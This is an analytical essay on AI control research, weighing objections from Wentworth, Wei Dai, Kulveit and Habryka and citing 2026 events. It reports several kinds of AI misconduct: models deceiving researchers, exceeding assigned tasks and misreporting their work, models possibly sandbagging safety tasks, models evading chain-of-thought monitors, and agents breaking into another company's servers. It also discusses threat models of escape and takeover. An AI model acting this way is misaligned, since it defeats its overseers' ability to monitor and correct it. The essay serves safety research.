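The comparison suggests that control makes better use of access, though it has no special claim to it. In three weeks at OpenAI, two people found flaws that the company then set about fixing, and recognizing them as flaws required no theory of AI progress. After eleven weeks at Anthropic, METR had a wide range and was unsure how to interpret it. But a red team that finds nothing has proved much less, so control's advantage is greatest when the evaluators find something.

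Having a criterion fixed in advance also made the study of research speed more useful, though that subject has nothing to do with control. Anthropic's safety policy contains a threshold for "dramatic acceleration" of AI research, which allowed an outsider to challenge the company on its own terms. Ajeya Cotra of METR, whom Zvi quotes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, said after reading her colleagues' report that Anthropic seemed to have crossed that threshold already. McCandlish promised a report on where Anthropic stood against its policy.

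### Who took up control, and why

*ControlConf 2026* describes AI control a year earlier as mostly a research conversation, with scattered papers, a few blog posts, and dedicated teams at UK AISI and Anthropic. The second annual conference, in April 2026, drew 200 researchers, company engineers and policy specialists. By then OpenAI was monitoring its internal coding agents, and Anthropic's programming tool Claude Code had an "auto mode", in which a model decides whether to allow each action so the user doesn't have to approve every command.

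The number of people doing control research is smaller than this might suggest. The researcher who argued for more alignment work estimated that 5–6% of technical safety researchers work on control and 20–25% on alignment. The underlying figures are full-time equivalents:

| | At established groups (about 750) | Also counting less established independents, fellows and student groups (about 1,500) |
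|---|---|---|
| Control | 40 | 100 |
| Alignment | 180 | 300 |

These numbers are rough. The researcher started from *AI safety field growth analysis 2025*, which put the whole technical field at about 600 full-time equivalents, and then adjusted by judgement. A good deal of work could also go under either heading. Still, ControlConf had twice as many attendees as the larger estimate gives for the entire control field. Unless that estimate is much too low, at least half of the attendees mainly did something other than control.

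This share is smaller than one would expect if being easy to judge were enough to attract researchers. Xu guessed that the right division among his readers would be close to half and half, and the field is far from that. But the agenda is only about three years old, and a single estimate can't show how fast it is growing without comparable figures for earlier years. It may also need fewer people. Xu guessed that control would run out of good ideas about twice as quickly as alignment, because there are fewer kinds of things to try.

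Alignment gets the larger share, and companies support a lot of the work, even though its researchers have worse ways of measuring progress. The commenter who wanted a smaller shift towards alignment attributed this to companies wanting better-behaved models for competitive as well as safety reasons, which makes it easier to get people to work on them. An agenda can therefore be popular without a clear test. Having a clear test also doesn't seem to be enough, since ARC's diamond-in-the-vault problem was as sharply defined as any in the field but did not produce a method that a company could install.

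Companies have mostly adopted the parts of control that suit them. Auto mode saves users the trouble of approving commands, and a company can monitor its coding agents without giving up much of their work. The Straits Times notes that AI companies and the Trump administration have also promoted outside evaluation as a way to make AI safer without slowing it down. The opening talk at ControlConf offered the hypothesis that there is a shortage of companies willing to give up capability for safety, not of safety techniques. If that is right, better test results alone will not persuade companies to adopt safeguards that reduce capability.

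Wei Dai pointed to a stronger commercial motive in his reply to Xu, objecting that better control makes AI more economically useful. Another commenter there complained that people who start thinking about control mostly come up with new commercial applications. A defender of control doubted that the additional research most worth doing would have much economic value. Both sides may be right about different kinds of research, since companies could profit from tools that let agents work unattended but have little commercial use for defences against a schemer that has not yet appeared.

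UK AISI had a dedicated control team when the field consisted largely of papers and blog posts. Cost and commercial interest do not explain why a government institute with no models to sell took up control so early, but an organisation that tests other people's systems has good reason to prefer an agenda that comes with a test. Xu gave a related reason for expecting control to spread. A successful control proposal comes with an argument that established security professionals might find convincing, whereas alignment has no comparable profession to vouch for it. Rein's exercise at Anthropic and the one at OpenAI also fit this explanation, since both resembled the work of security testers whom a company invites to try to break in.

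For companies, it is harder to separate clarity from a small loss of usefulness, because control research reports how much usefulness a safeguard sacrifices. Company staff often complain about impractical suggestions from safety researchers, as Shlegeris notes in a post for Redwood Research, and measuring the loss helps to answer that complaint. Control is easy to judge partly because a company can see in advance that a safeguard will sacrifice little usefulness. This clarity probably helped such safeguards spread faster than they otherwise would have.

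There is less sign that being easy to judge has helped safeguards that require giving up a lot of useful work. The best evidence would be a company that gave up that much work because a control evaluation had shown its less demanding safeguards to be inadequate. OpenAI made that kind of sacrifice when it took its internal model offline, but it did so after the model had misbehaved in actual use.

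## The objection that control stops short of superhuman systems

Control's proponents agree that if a company keeps building stronger models, even the full set of safeguards control researchers could offer would at some point stop working. Redwood Research wrote in 2024 that its approach "won't work for arbitrarily powerful AIs", because the humans and weaker models that check a powerful model's work would eventually fall too far behind it. The dispute is about how much of the danger comes from models beyond that point.

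### Wentworth's argument

Wentworth thinks nearly all of it does. *The Case Against AI Control Research*, which he published in January 2025, rests on four premises:

1. Control addresses only deliberate scheming, and only in early transformatively useful AI.
2. Most of the danger comes from later and stronger AI, above all superintelligence.
3. Nobody knows how to align a superintelligence, so the hope is that early AI will solve that problem.
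4. This will most likely fail because the early AI produces slop and people can't tell.

If all four are true, control can do little about the total risk even if every safeguard works.

Many researchers put the chance of an AI catastrophe somewhere between 2% and 20%. Wentworth finds this range sensible as an estimate of how likely an early system is to scheme successfully, but he thinks these researchers have left out most of the risk.

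Shlegeris accepts the first premise with small qualifications. Control might still matter for superintelligence if its lessons carried over, but Wentworth doubts they would, and says control researchers mostly doubt it too. He imagines companies reaching stronger AI by letting models reason at much greater length, until the record of a model's reasoning resembles that of an entire society. Nobody could read it all, and spot checks would help little because each passage would depend on so much context. Even honest passages might reveal little about what the system would do. Wentworth compares this to a charity whose staff talk constantly about reducing poverty while its work has different effects.

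He also thinks it doesn't help to assume that AI will improve in many small steps. Each generation would then have to solve alignment for the next, and people would need the first generation to start that chain correctly.

### How slop gets through

In Wentworth's story, a company builds an AI that greatly speeds up research, and its alignment team asks the AI how to align a superintelligence. The AI gives a plausible answer. The team has only worked on weaker systems, and it can't test the answer on a superintelligence without risking everyone's lives. So the team accepts the answer, the company lets its AI improve itself, and no one notices the mistake until it is too late.

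He describes several variations. The AI may flatter the team by finding clever arguments for ideas the team already likes. The team may ask it to criticise its own proposal, and get criticisms that sound thorough but miss the fatal flaw. In another, somebody examines the AI and correctly concludes that it isn't scheming, but its answer is still wrong.

A commenter asked whether, once an AI had solved famous problems in physics or biology, people would know it was capable of more than slop. Wentworth expected the same AI to make real breakthroughs in fields where experts can check the results and to produce slop in alignment. Training rewards whatever evaluators approve of. When work is hard to check, evaluators make predictable mistakes, and a model can score well by exploiting those mistakes.

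Slop can therefore pass a check that would catch a liar. Shlegeris suggested asking an AI the same question twice in different words, since even a very clever liar would have trouble inventing consistent false answers. Wentworth replied that the typical falsehood would be a natural mistake, or a wrong opinion that most human experts hold and had rewarded in training. The AI could easily repeat either.

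But some alignment research is much easier to check than the kind in Wentworth's story. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), sorts research by how people evaluate it. For some research, they only need to check whether a number improved. In normal science, they can ask whether a hypothesis fits the data and what it predicts. In conceptual research, such as philosophy, they mostly have to think about it, and people have a poor record of reaching agreement that way. Carlsmith counts a lot of alignment research as normal science. He wants to automate that part first and use it to find better ways of checking the rest, for example by studying how models behave when they move from tasks people can check to tasks people can't.

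This would make slop less of a threat. Somebody would still have to judge whether a plan that worked on weaker systems would work on a superintelligence, though, and that judgement is largely conceptual.

So far, events have mostly gone as Wentworth expected. In April 2026, Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* reported that AIs seem to "barely try at all" on tasks that are very hard to check, mainly conceptual and writing ones. Yet Luisa Rodriguez recounts in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that by the end of the year AI had helped settle a mathematical problem open for 87 years.

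In November, Redwood Research drew attention to OpenAI's disclosure that its model Astra consistently did worse on safety and alignment tasks than on tasks that advance AI capabilities. The gap could be slop, or it could arise because alignment is a young field with few good examples to train on. The model could also be holding back on purpose, which is the explanation control researchers would most want to rule out. Whatever the cause, OpenAI noticed the gap, whereas in Wentworth's story nobody notices.

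### Shlegeris's replies

Shlegeris found the argument "very unconvincing" as a reason to give control less than, say, 20% of all safety research effort. He mainly replied that stopping early schemers from escaping or massively sabotaging research is good in almost any future. He thought it was up to sceptics to show that such schemers wouldn't be a problem. But he admitted that he had never justified an estimate of how much stopping them matters. That would require detailed forecasts, such as whether escaped AIs might push companies into building a superintelligence they would otherwise have avoided.

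He also said that control includes getting useful research out of a scheming AI. Redwood had mostly studied how to prevent single catastrophes because that is simpler, and it hoped to do more on the research problem. He considers it valuable to get useful research out of an AI that isn't scheming, but he doesn't count that as control. Slop from an honest AI is therefore outside the agenda, as Wentworth had complained. Shlegeris doesn't see this as a reason to abandon control, which he had never offered as a complete plan.

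A defender of control then pointed out that Wentworth's view seemed to imply it wouldn't matter if huge numbers of AIs as clever as the mathematician John von Neumann were all scheming. Wentworth answered that he didn't expect that situation to arise. The decisive AIs might arrive before there were huge numbers of such systems. Reading the systems' written reasoning might be enough to stop them, or they might not scheme, or might fail to cooperate. He thought at least one of these was far more likely than the standard story about scheming.

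METR's exercise at Anthropic somewhat supports his point about written reasoning, because monitors would have caught the attacker almost at once if they could have read the attacker's notes. But the exercise also supports work on control, since somebody has to build those monitors and check that they work.

About eight months after the original post, Wentworth wrote to correct the impression that he had left Shlegeris unanswered. He said that Shlegeris had not really argued against the core of the critique, and that he himself had not argued much against Shlegeris's belief that early scheming is a serious problem. They had identified the crux of their disagreement but had not debated it, which he said was fine.

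Others in the discussion disputed the third premise instead. One commenter argued that early AIs can leave the problem of aligning a superintelligence to their successors. They only have to help make those successors at least as trustworthy as human researchers, which is easier. Carlsmith similarly argues that if people could align a superintelligence unaided, they could also align a system that only does research as well as top human experts, and that such a system would then speed up everything else.

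The commenter thought scheming was perhaps the main thing that could make this plan very hard, which would make control more important than Wentworth allows. Another participant, who had been sceptical of control, agreed that aiming for trustworthy successors much improved the prospects. But the participant was nervous about ever trusting the successors enough to stop monitoring them, because the methods that would best justify that trust also seemed to need the most new research.

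### Two stages of risk

One commenter put numbers on Wentworth's two stages. People have to survive both the early systems and the later ones, so

survival = (1 − early risk) × (1 − later risk)

The commenter set early risk at 10% and later risk at 99%, which gives a survival chance of 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.009. An extra billion dollars for control would halve the early risk and raise survival to 0.0095. The same sum for alignment would cut the later risk to 98% and raise survival to 0.018. Alignment would therefore add 18 times as much to the chance of survival as control would. The commenter still thought control deserved billions, because even one extra chance in 2,000 of saving humanity would be cheap at a billion dollars.

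This ranking depends heavily on the later risk being 99%. The table shows what happens if that risk is lower and the two projects still reduce risk by five percentage points and one percentage point.

| Later risk | Survival with no extra spending | After halving early risk | After cutting later risk by one point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 0.009 | 0.0095 | 0.018 |
| 82% | 0.162 | 0.171 | 0.171 |
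| 30% | 0.63 | 0.665 | 0.639 |

Control adds almost four times as much as alignment if the later risk is 30%, and the two add the same amount if it is 82%. This is because getting safely through the first stage matters more when people are more likely to survive the second.

However, a one-point gain may be too pessimistic when the risk is only 30%. The commenter originally assumed that a billion dollars roughly doubles the odds of survival at either stage. Doubling odds of 7 to 3 would cut the later risk from 30% to about 18% and raise overall survival to 0.74, well above what control achieves. On that assumption, the money should always go to whichever stage is riskier. Someone who believes the later stage is riskier can justify putting control first only if they think control research reduces its share of the risk more easily.

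Control's supporters believe roughly this. A participant in a related discussion guessed that perhaps a third of the risk comes from schemers that appear before AI makes human researchers obsolete and two-thirds comes later, but added that the later risk is significantly harder to work on.

The model also treats the two stages as independent, which they probably aren't. A schemer that sabotages alignment research in the first stage makes the second more dangerous. If control halved the early risk and also lowered the later risk from 99% to 98.5% by preventing sabotage, the chance of survival would be 0.95 × 0.015, or about 0.014. Control would match alignment if it lowered the later risk to about 98.1%. So even someone as pessimistic as Wentworth about superintelligence could favour control if they thought early schemers were likely to ruin the research that later safety depends on. Wentworth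 and Shlegeris did not debate this crux.

### The control window

The researcher who proposed eight times as much effort on alignment as on control reached a conclusion close to Wentworth's by a different route. In the post, the researcher asks over what range of capability an AI could take over without control measures but not with them, and calls this range the control window. If control is to help by letting people get alignment research out of misaligned AIs, most of that research has to happen while the AIs are inside the window.

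The researcher illustrates the idea with an invented scale. Without any control research, the weakest AI that could take over scores 200 points. Basic safeguards raise that threshold to 225, so the window is 25 points wide. The researcher expects it to stay narrow. Taking over the world is hard, so an AI at 200 is already very capable, and widening the window means containing an even more capable one. Alignment researchers work with training methods and data, which can be awkward but aren't adversaries. The researcher expects alignment techniques to keep working over a larger range, though perhaps not all the way to superintelligence.

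The proposed eight-to-one ratio of alignment to control effort is a judgement. The researcher roughly estimates that the field already puts three to four and a half times as much effort into alignment as into control. The extra people for alignment would come from other areas, such as interpretability, and control would keep the people it has. The researcher added that being off the ideal ratio by a factor of two was not egregious.

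Some people replied that control becomes useful earlier than the post assumes. An AI too weak to take over might still have its own long-term goals and could sabotage alignment research or set up a group of secret copies. If control prevented this, later models would be better aligned and less able to escape, even though no early model had been a threat to the world by itself.

Another reply went further and argued that control-style safeguards help even with models that aren't scheming. Suppose a model cheats in 10% of cases on difficult, hard-to-oversee work, including many alignment experiments. Monitoring might reduce this to 2%, which would make the research more reliable. If so, control could catch some of the slop Wentworth describes. The reply suggested a ratio of two or three to one.

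A third reader disputed that alignment researchers face an easier opponent than control researchers do, and would rather contend with a clever AI than with the training process. Alignment researchers train a model directly to look aligned, and that process will exploit any flaw in how they measure alignment.

Xu guessed that the right division was close to half and half, so the proposals range from one to one up to eight to one. Everyone involved is estimating how far two sets of techniques would keep working as systems gain capabilities that none has today.

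### Strategies people would not recognise

Carlsmith explains why the window in which control works might close by pointing to superhuman strategies, which are ways of gaining power that humans could not have thought of themselves, or could not recognise as a problem while an AI was carrying them out. A red team will not test a strategy of the first kind, and human overseers will let one of the second kind through. The claim that a red team attacks at least as well as the model would then be false, and any conclusion drawn from it would be unsupported.

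Redwood Research had described much the same limit. It feared an AI whose work looks innocent but has a harmful effect that experts couldn't explain after months of study. If a model became that good at hacking or persuasion, the safeguards would probably fail. The evaluation might fail too, since the red team would struggle to measure such an ability. Redwood thought early transformatively useful AI would probably not have such skills, because the most valuable work doesn't require them. It also expected a model's ability to hack or persuade to grow roughly in step with its general ability unless the company trained it specially. But it called the possibility of a model picking up such a skill by accident "a serious concern".

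Control might work on more capable systems if other AIs could recognise what humans can't. Carlsmith thinks this could work if people can build up from weaker AIs they already trust. He calls relying on AIs that might themselves be scheming "an extremely dicey game", because a superintelligence might also find superhuman ways to collude with its overseers.

Carlsmith concludes that restricting what AIs can do is most promising before they become superintelligent, and that people will probably need a mature science of AI motives by the time they build a full superintelligence. He thinks safeguards could still help a little then, since an AI that finds it harder to take over has less reason to try. He and Wentworth agree about where control stops working, but Carlsmith regards getting useful work out of roughly human-level AIs, partly by restricting them, as one of humanity's most promising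 paths.

Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of advanced technology, is more pessimistic. His November 2025 paper *Control Inversion* argues that a superintelligence would take power away from the people who built it, and that humans could not keep meaningful control of it. Meaningful control, for Aguirre, means being able to understand the system, change its goals, set limits on its behaviour, override its decisions and shut it down in an emergency.

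Aguirre has three arguments. If the AI's goals differ from ours, controlling it means fighting an opponent that is faster and better at strategy. Even if its goals were perfectly aligned, the gap in speed and depth of thought would make human control impossible or meaningless. And competing companies have strong reasons to hand over more and more decisions to AI.

He illustrates the second argument with a chief executive who lives at one-fiftieth of the speed of the company. While the executive sleeps for eight hours, 400 hours pass for the staff, or ten ordinary working weeks. In *Import AI 435*, his newsletter on AI research, Jack Clark (2025) of Anthropic writes that the staff would mean well but couldn't wait for someone who is hardly ever available, so they would work around the executive and gradually take over the executive's powers. Clark called the analogy "quite persuasive".

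Aguirre means more by control than Redwood does. A control evaluation tests only whether a model can cause certain listed outcomes, and a set of safeguards could pass even if nobody understood the model or could change its goals. The slow executive analogy is therefore a weaker objection to Redwood's agenda than to the hope that humans will stay in charge of the world. But Aguirre's first argument applies to both, and Redwood also expects control to fail eventually in the unequal contest it describes. Aguirre allows that people might build a controllable superintelligence by formally verifying each system and expanding its abilities gradually, though this would require companies to reverse most of their current priorities.

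*AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (2026) takes nearly the opposite view, arguing that the immediate danger comes less from how intelligent an AI is than from how much critical infrastructure it controls. It argues that even a superintelligence that could manipulate people would have to get past institutional and technical barriers, such as a physical key or a rule that several people must authorise an action. It also predicts that major breakthroughs will take months or years, because experiments take time however clever the experimenter is.

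The paper acknowledges that its approach can't stop an AI that bypasses the barriers before anyone reacts and acts the moment it gains control. It says this is characteristic of purely digital settings, such as those where an AI can move money or reconfigure cloud computers at machine speed. This is a large exception for AI control because control researchers expect the first serious attacks to happen on an AI company's own servers, which are such a setting.

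### What a control evaluation can't measure

A control evaluation tests whether a particular set of safeguards would stop a particular model, and none of these disputes is about that. An honest model that produced only slop would score no worse than one that produced brilliant work, unless the researchers could tell the difference when they rated its usefulness.

The result also cannot be extended to stronger systems. *Who Can Say No?* (2026), a paper on who should be accountable for AI, reports a warning from the scientific panel on AI set up by the UN General Assembly that showing one can prevent a critical incident today gives no assurance that humans can keep control of more capable systems. Control's proponents would agree, which is why they want companies to repeat the test for each new model. Repeating it can show that control no longer works, at least if the red team is good enough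 to notice, but not how dangerous models beyond that point would be.

Researchers could get evidence about slop in other ways. They could give a model alignment problems whose answers they already know, without telling the model that they know them, and compare its work with its work on problems that are easy to check. It is much harder to think of an experiment that could show how dangerous a superintelligence will be before somebody builds one.

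### How close the systems of late 2026 are

Redwood defines the scope of control clearly enough to compare it with current systems. Its argument for control depends on the order in which AI crosses three thresholds. An AI is "very dangerous" if it could cause an existential catastrophe when nobody takes countermeasures. It is "transformatively useful" if it could substantially reduce the risk from later AIs, probably by speeding up research and some other tasks by "perhaps 30x". It is "uncontrollable" if no practical safeguards could contain it. Redwood expects AI to cross the first two thresholds before the third.

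The best systems of late 2026 are still far below the 30-fold standard. METR's study of Anthropic estimated that the company was progressing 1.9 times as fast as a year earlier, and Rodriguez reports METR's best guess that AI accounts for about 80% of the speed-up. On those figures, AI alone would have made progress about 1.7 times as fast. AI was already helping a year earlier, so its full effect must be somewhat larger, but it would have to be many times larger to reach 30.

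Other figures are higher. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that staff who used the company's most capable internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive, double what they had said of an earlier model a few months before. That figure comes from informal polls and interviews. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, from June, says its engineers ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did on average from 2021 to 2025, but more code need not mean better models. If both numbers are roughly right, most of the time that staff save on individual tasks doesn't speed up overall progress.

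People also still direct the work. Anthropic wrote in June that AI could not yet design and develop its own successor without human help. According to Știrile ProTV's *Inteligența artificială începe să-și accelereze propria dezvoltare*, METR found in November that AI still could not make very significant and fully autonomous contributions to the essential stages of training, but saw signs that such contributions would soon matter more. OpenAI may be moving in the same direction. The company rated its model Astra 6.2 "High" for self-improvement in November, according to *2027*, a personal blog post by therandomarchivist.

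AI may be becoming dangerous before it becomes very useful. In the July attack on Hugging Face, hundreds of agents broke into another company's servers when AI had perhaps doubled the speed of research. The attack was far from an existential catastrophe, and people could still work out afterwards what the agents had done. But hacking is one of the skills that Redwood hoped would not advance far beyond AI's other skills.

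If systems do reach the range Redwood had in mind, it will matter how long they stay there. Redwood gives an example in which humans would need 30 years of research to make all earlier safety work obsolete. An AI that sped up research 30-fold would need one year, plus three months for the company to set up its safeguards. An AI that sped it up 3,000-fold would need only about four days, but the company would still need the three months. Using the much more dangerous system would therefore save only about a year.

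Redwood warned that a company building stronger AI as fast as it can might go from a transformatively useful system to an uncontrollable one in less than a year. That would not leave the 15 months in Redwood's example. Redwood hoped that the leading companies would be one to three years ahead of everyone else and would use that lead to wait. METR found no clear evidence of major obstacles that would slow progress over the coming year, so a company that wants those 15 months will probably have to slow down on purpose.

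## The objection that work on well-specified problems can raise the risk

A company is more likely to slow down if its leaders can see an unsolved problem. Solving the problem removes that reason to wait. Wei Dai's *Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems* (November 2025) argues that some safety research may do more harm than good for this reason.

### Wei Dai's argument

His argument has three steps:

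1. Leaders and policymakers are unlikely to deploy an AI, or allow others to, while a legible problem looks unsolved to them.
2. They may well deploy it while illegible problems are open, because they don't notice or understand those problems.
3. Solving the legible problems therefore brings deployment forward and leaves less time for the illegible ones.

Wei Dai compares work on highly legible problems to work that makes AI more capable, because both lead companies to deploy dangerous systems sooner. He thinks the expected value of work on legible problems for preventing an existential catastrophe is low or even negative. He also thinks that once someone has made an obscure problem legible, further work on it may become harmful if other obscure problems remain, and he would like researchers to move on at that point.

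He gave no examples of illegible problems at first, because he expected readers to dismiss any he named. A few days later he listed many in *Problems I’ve Tried to Legibilize*. For example, AI could give some people so much power that it corrupts their values, or reveals what those values already were. AI systems could also manipulate people without anyone intending it. A company could stop every escape attempt by its models and still face both problems.

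Wei Dai did not apply his argument to AI control, so applying it here is an inference. One commenter came close, naming control as an example of the imperfect solutions that suit the first AIs able to automate AI research, but rejected Wei Dai's conclusion. The argument fits the part of the agenda that deals with a model breaking out of the company's servers. Any executive can understand that danger, and a passed control evaluation would reassure one who was worried about it. Although control is well specified, not all of the problems it addresses are legible. Control researchers also study models that quietly spoil research projects, which is much harder to notice.

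A failed control evaluation would have the opposite effect of a pass, because it would show leaders a problem they still have to solve. Wei Dai thinks that making an illegible problem highly legible is almost as good as solving it. By his reasoning, building tests for safeguards is safer work than building the safeguards themselves.

### Objections to the argument

Wentworth, the critic of control, shared some of Wei Dai's concern but distrusted arguments that an improvement is bad because other people will respond to it badly. Wei Dai answered that capabilities research also causes harm through other people's bad decisions, such as deploying a system too early. Wentworth thought capabilities research was different because it directly builds something dangerous. He worried more that work on legible problems makes the illegible ones worse. His main example was training models on human ratings,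 which can teach a model to look good to its raters.

Wei Dai himself mentions a counterargument, which he attributes to Paul Christiano, that researchers may need to solve a legible problem, such as aligning current models, before they have the skills and knowledge to solve a less legible one. Another commenter similarly argued that the best time to work on a danger may be when researchers can demonstrate it on real models and improve their methods by experiment, which is also when the danger is most legible.

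The most common objection was that leaders will deploy AI systems anyway. One commenter noted that the Pentagon announced a $200 million contract with xAI about a week after the company's chatbot, Grok, called itself "MechaHitler". Another expected competition to push companies into releasing a system even if somebody clearly showed them a 20% chance of catastrophe. A third compared AI models to online software, which companies release early because they can fix it later.

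Wei Dai replied that one could restate the argument in terms of problems that are "actually likely to gate deployment". His examples included models that say they want to cause human extinction or that help terrorists build biological weapons. This answers the objection but narrows the argument, which now applies to control only if companies would delay deployment until they had solved scheming.

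In an example with invented numbers, a company can release a model now or in two years. If the legible problem is unsolved at release, it carries a 20% risk of catastrophe. The illegible problems carry a 30% risk if the model is released now and a 20% risk if it is released in two years, after more research. The legible problem would be solved now with extra work, and in two years without it.

| Company | Risk without the extra work | Risk with the extra work |
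|---|---|---|
| Waits until the legible problem is solved | 20% | 30% |
| Releases the model now in any case | 44% | 30% |

The 44% comes from facing both risks at once, which is 1 − 0.8 × 0.7. The extra work adds 10 points of risk if the company would have waited and removes 14 if it would not. If q is the probability that the company would have waited, the work does more harm than good when

10q > 14(1 − q)

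or when q is above about 58%. Researchers who agree about every danger in this example could still disagree about whether to do the work, because they expect different things of the company.

### What companies did in 2026

OpenAI's decision to cancel GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October 2026, is good evidence that companies sometimes wait. Gangwar (2026) reports in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra* that the model failed to follow instructions in internal tests, tried to deceive researchers and went beyond its assigned tasks. OpenAI described the problem more mildly, saying the model wasn't as good as the company wanted at staying within its authorisation or at telling users what work it had done (Bloomberg, *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release*, 2026).

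Those faults were legible, but they were also bad for business, since few customers want an agent that exceeds its instructions and misreports the results. The case is weaker evidence of how OpenAI would treat a danger that its customers would never notice.

The wait was also short, with OpenAI releasing GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, about seven weeks after news of the cancellation. According to OpenAI's test results, quoted in Zvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the new model did about as well on most alignment evaluations as GPT-6 Astra, which was already on sale, but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work. Poor reporting had been one of the reasons for holding back GPT-6.1 Astra. These comparisons don't cover the cancelled model, so GPT-6.2 Astra may still have been a large improvement on it, but OpenAI did not wait until the reporting problem had gone away.

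If a model reaches the "Critical" level of cyber risk, OpenAI's written rules require the company to halt further development until it has specified safeguards of a matching standard. Help Net Security's *GPT-6.1 Terra meets OpenAI's Critical cyber threshold* (2026) explains that a model reaches this level if it can, for example, find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help.

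OpenAI gave GPT-6 Astra this rating on 1 September 2026, and *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (Ruberry, 2026) reported its release two days later. The company restricted access to the model's most advanced hacking abilities. According to the model's system card, OpenAI had also adopted safeguards much like those that control researchers study, including stricter isolation and monitoring of everything the model did. By late October it was selling GPT-6.1 Terra, a cheaper model with the same rating, to ordinary subscribers. Terra kept the protections built for Astra and cost half as much as its predecessor.

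This is close to the sequence Wei Dai fears. A danger that leaders understood delayed a model, safeguards helped to satisfy the company's rule, and the release went ahead. But OpenAI had paused work on Astra only about a month earlier, according to *OpenAI warns about how good Astra model is at cracking cybersecurity* (Fadilpašić, 2026). If companies wait for weeks, better safeguards can bring a release forward only by weeks. In the invented example, illegible risk falls by 10 points in two years. At a steady rate, releasing the model seven weeks sooner would add about 0.7 points, which is very little compared with the benefit of solving the legible problem.

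At least one published safety problem did not stop OpenAI from releasing Astra. Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports OpenAI's finding that Astra-class models could evade monitors that read their written reasoning. OpenAI stressed that it had mostly seen this in tests that pushed the model to evade the monitors, and that Astra was less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to break safety restrictions. Still, OpenAI's leaders released the model knowing that one of their main safeguards had a weakness. According to Zvi, OpenAI later found that GPT-6.2 Astra was even better at evading this kind of monitoring in some tests.

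In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, and its new policy lets it continue if it has no significant lead over its competitors.

These decisions suggest that companies will wait weeks while they fix a problem they can see, which is too short a delay for Wei Dai's argument to be a strong objection to control. His argument would be stronger if companies believed a model could kill large numbers of people, because they might then wait much longer. No company has yet had to make that decision with clear evidence of such a danger.

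### Failures that would have served as warnings

Jan Kulveit, another AI safety researcher, argued in March 2025 that control may increase existential risk by preventing the medium-sized incidents that would make people cautious. A model that escapes or behaves strangely, without gaining much power, could alarm governments while there is still time to act. Control is good at preventing such incidents but much weaker against an AI capable of taking over the world. It might therefore reduce the number of warnings without preventing a takeover.

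Greenblatt asked in reply whether Kulveit would also favour publishing the weights of an AI that could earn money by itself and automate whole fields of research. A model's weights are the numbers it learned in training, and anyone who has them can run it. Greenblatt reasoned that if visible harm is valuable because it makes people careful, the case for publishing the weights is stronger than the case against control, since publication would also help outside researchers.

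Greenblatt thought this view was coherent, but he expected it to lead to a very large number of deaths. The damage would probably also make an AI takeover easier by weakening humanity. And since anyone could use the published model to automate AI research, governments could hardly slow that research down even if they wanted to. Someone unwilling to accept these harms could instead hope for warnings from earlier, weaker AIs, but he argued that they should then want control to stop the stronger ones from escaping.

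This is a good reply for powerful models, but it doesn't show that companies should prevent every failure by weak ones, whose mistakes might teach people something without doing much harm.

The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 fits Kulveit's argument fairly well. OpenAI later tested the safeguards it was using in its products at the time and said it believed they would have prevented the attack. If the agents had been running under those safeguards, the public would probably have had one less warning. Bloomberg reports that, after a series of incidents in which test models got into other organisations' systems, OpenAI and Anthropic both said it would make sense to pace development. OpenAI also briefly paused training of its most capable models, then resumed after cutting off their internet access. So far, visible failures seem to have led to tighter safeguards and short pauses more than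 to a lasting slowdown.

Control can also produce warnings, because its monitors may catch a model trying to misbehave. In *How useful is “AI Control” as a framing on AI X-Risk?*, a written conversation from March 2024, Greenblatt and Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, agreed that an important aim of control is to catch such attempts and use each one to improve both the technology and society's response.

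Habryka expected companies to find clear cases of scheming, but he doubted these would change much, because airtight evidence would be hard to get and companies would still have strong commercial reasons to continue. He pointed out that researchers had already built models that looked like schemers, and he didn't expect this to lead to drastic regulation. Greenblatt thought one convincing case was more likely to help by provoking a serious public response than by showing researchers how to fix the problem.

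That response depends on who finds out. If agents break into another company's servers, the victim can complain, but if a monitor stops them first, only the developer knows, and it may prefer to say nothing. Kulveit's objection is therefore strongest when companies can keep such cases to themselves. Requiring companies to report them would preserve much of the warning that a successful break-in provides, without the damage.

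### Whether control encourages companies to build stronger models

Greenblatt often reasons that future researchers will have powerful AIs to help them, so they will be able to do any work on making much stronger AI safe better than people can today. Habryka said this reasoning gave him perhaps "the most fear" about control. How much work people can get from controlled AIs depends heavily on how capable the AIs are, so he expected control researchers to keep wanting stronger models, which would do more alignment research and provide more evidence about scheming.

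He also distrusted any plan that amounts to becoming smarter first and working out what to do afterwards. New abilities might speed up AI development more than safety research. The people who got them first would have strong reasons to resist a coordinated slowdown, so they might use their AIs to prevent one.

The incentive to scale models comes from the purpose of the agenda, since 60% of a very capable model's work is worth more than 60% of a mediocre model's. The usual usefulness score does not reward scaling directly, because a stronger model changes what 100% stands for without automatically raising the percentage.

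Greenblatt distinguished what safety-minded people at an AI company should do from what will happen in practice. He thought they should apply control, delay further scaling for as long as they can once they have transformatively useful AI, and use that AI to prepare for stronger systems. He agreed that they need a plan for this in advance and that it would be "pretty embarrassing" not to have one. He also said that severely restricting scaling right away would be better, if it were viable. He sees control as partly meant for a world in which companies won't stop scaling.

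Habryka also expected companies to use control mainly to get AIs to do capabilities research, which would leave less time for safety. Greenblatt did not think this was a reason for a company to do without control, but he accepted that it could make control research harmful overall. In defence of control research, he said that preventing escapes does not obviously help anyone build stronger models. A misaligned AI might also want capabilities research to outpace safety research, and might work harder on capabilities. If nobody had prepared for such an AI, safety research would fall even further behind.

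So Habryka's worry applies more to methods for getting extra work out of a model than to methods for containing it. But containment can also make scaling more acceptable. OpenAI, for example, resumed training its most capable models after cutting off their internet access. That measure may have ended a pause that would otherwise have lasted a year, or it may only have made the training safer because the company would have resumed within weeks anyway. Nobody outside the company can say which is closer to the truth.

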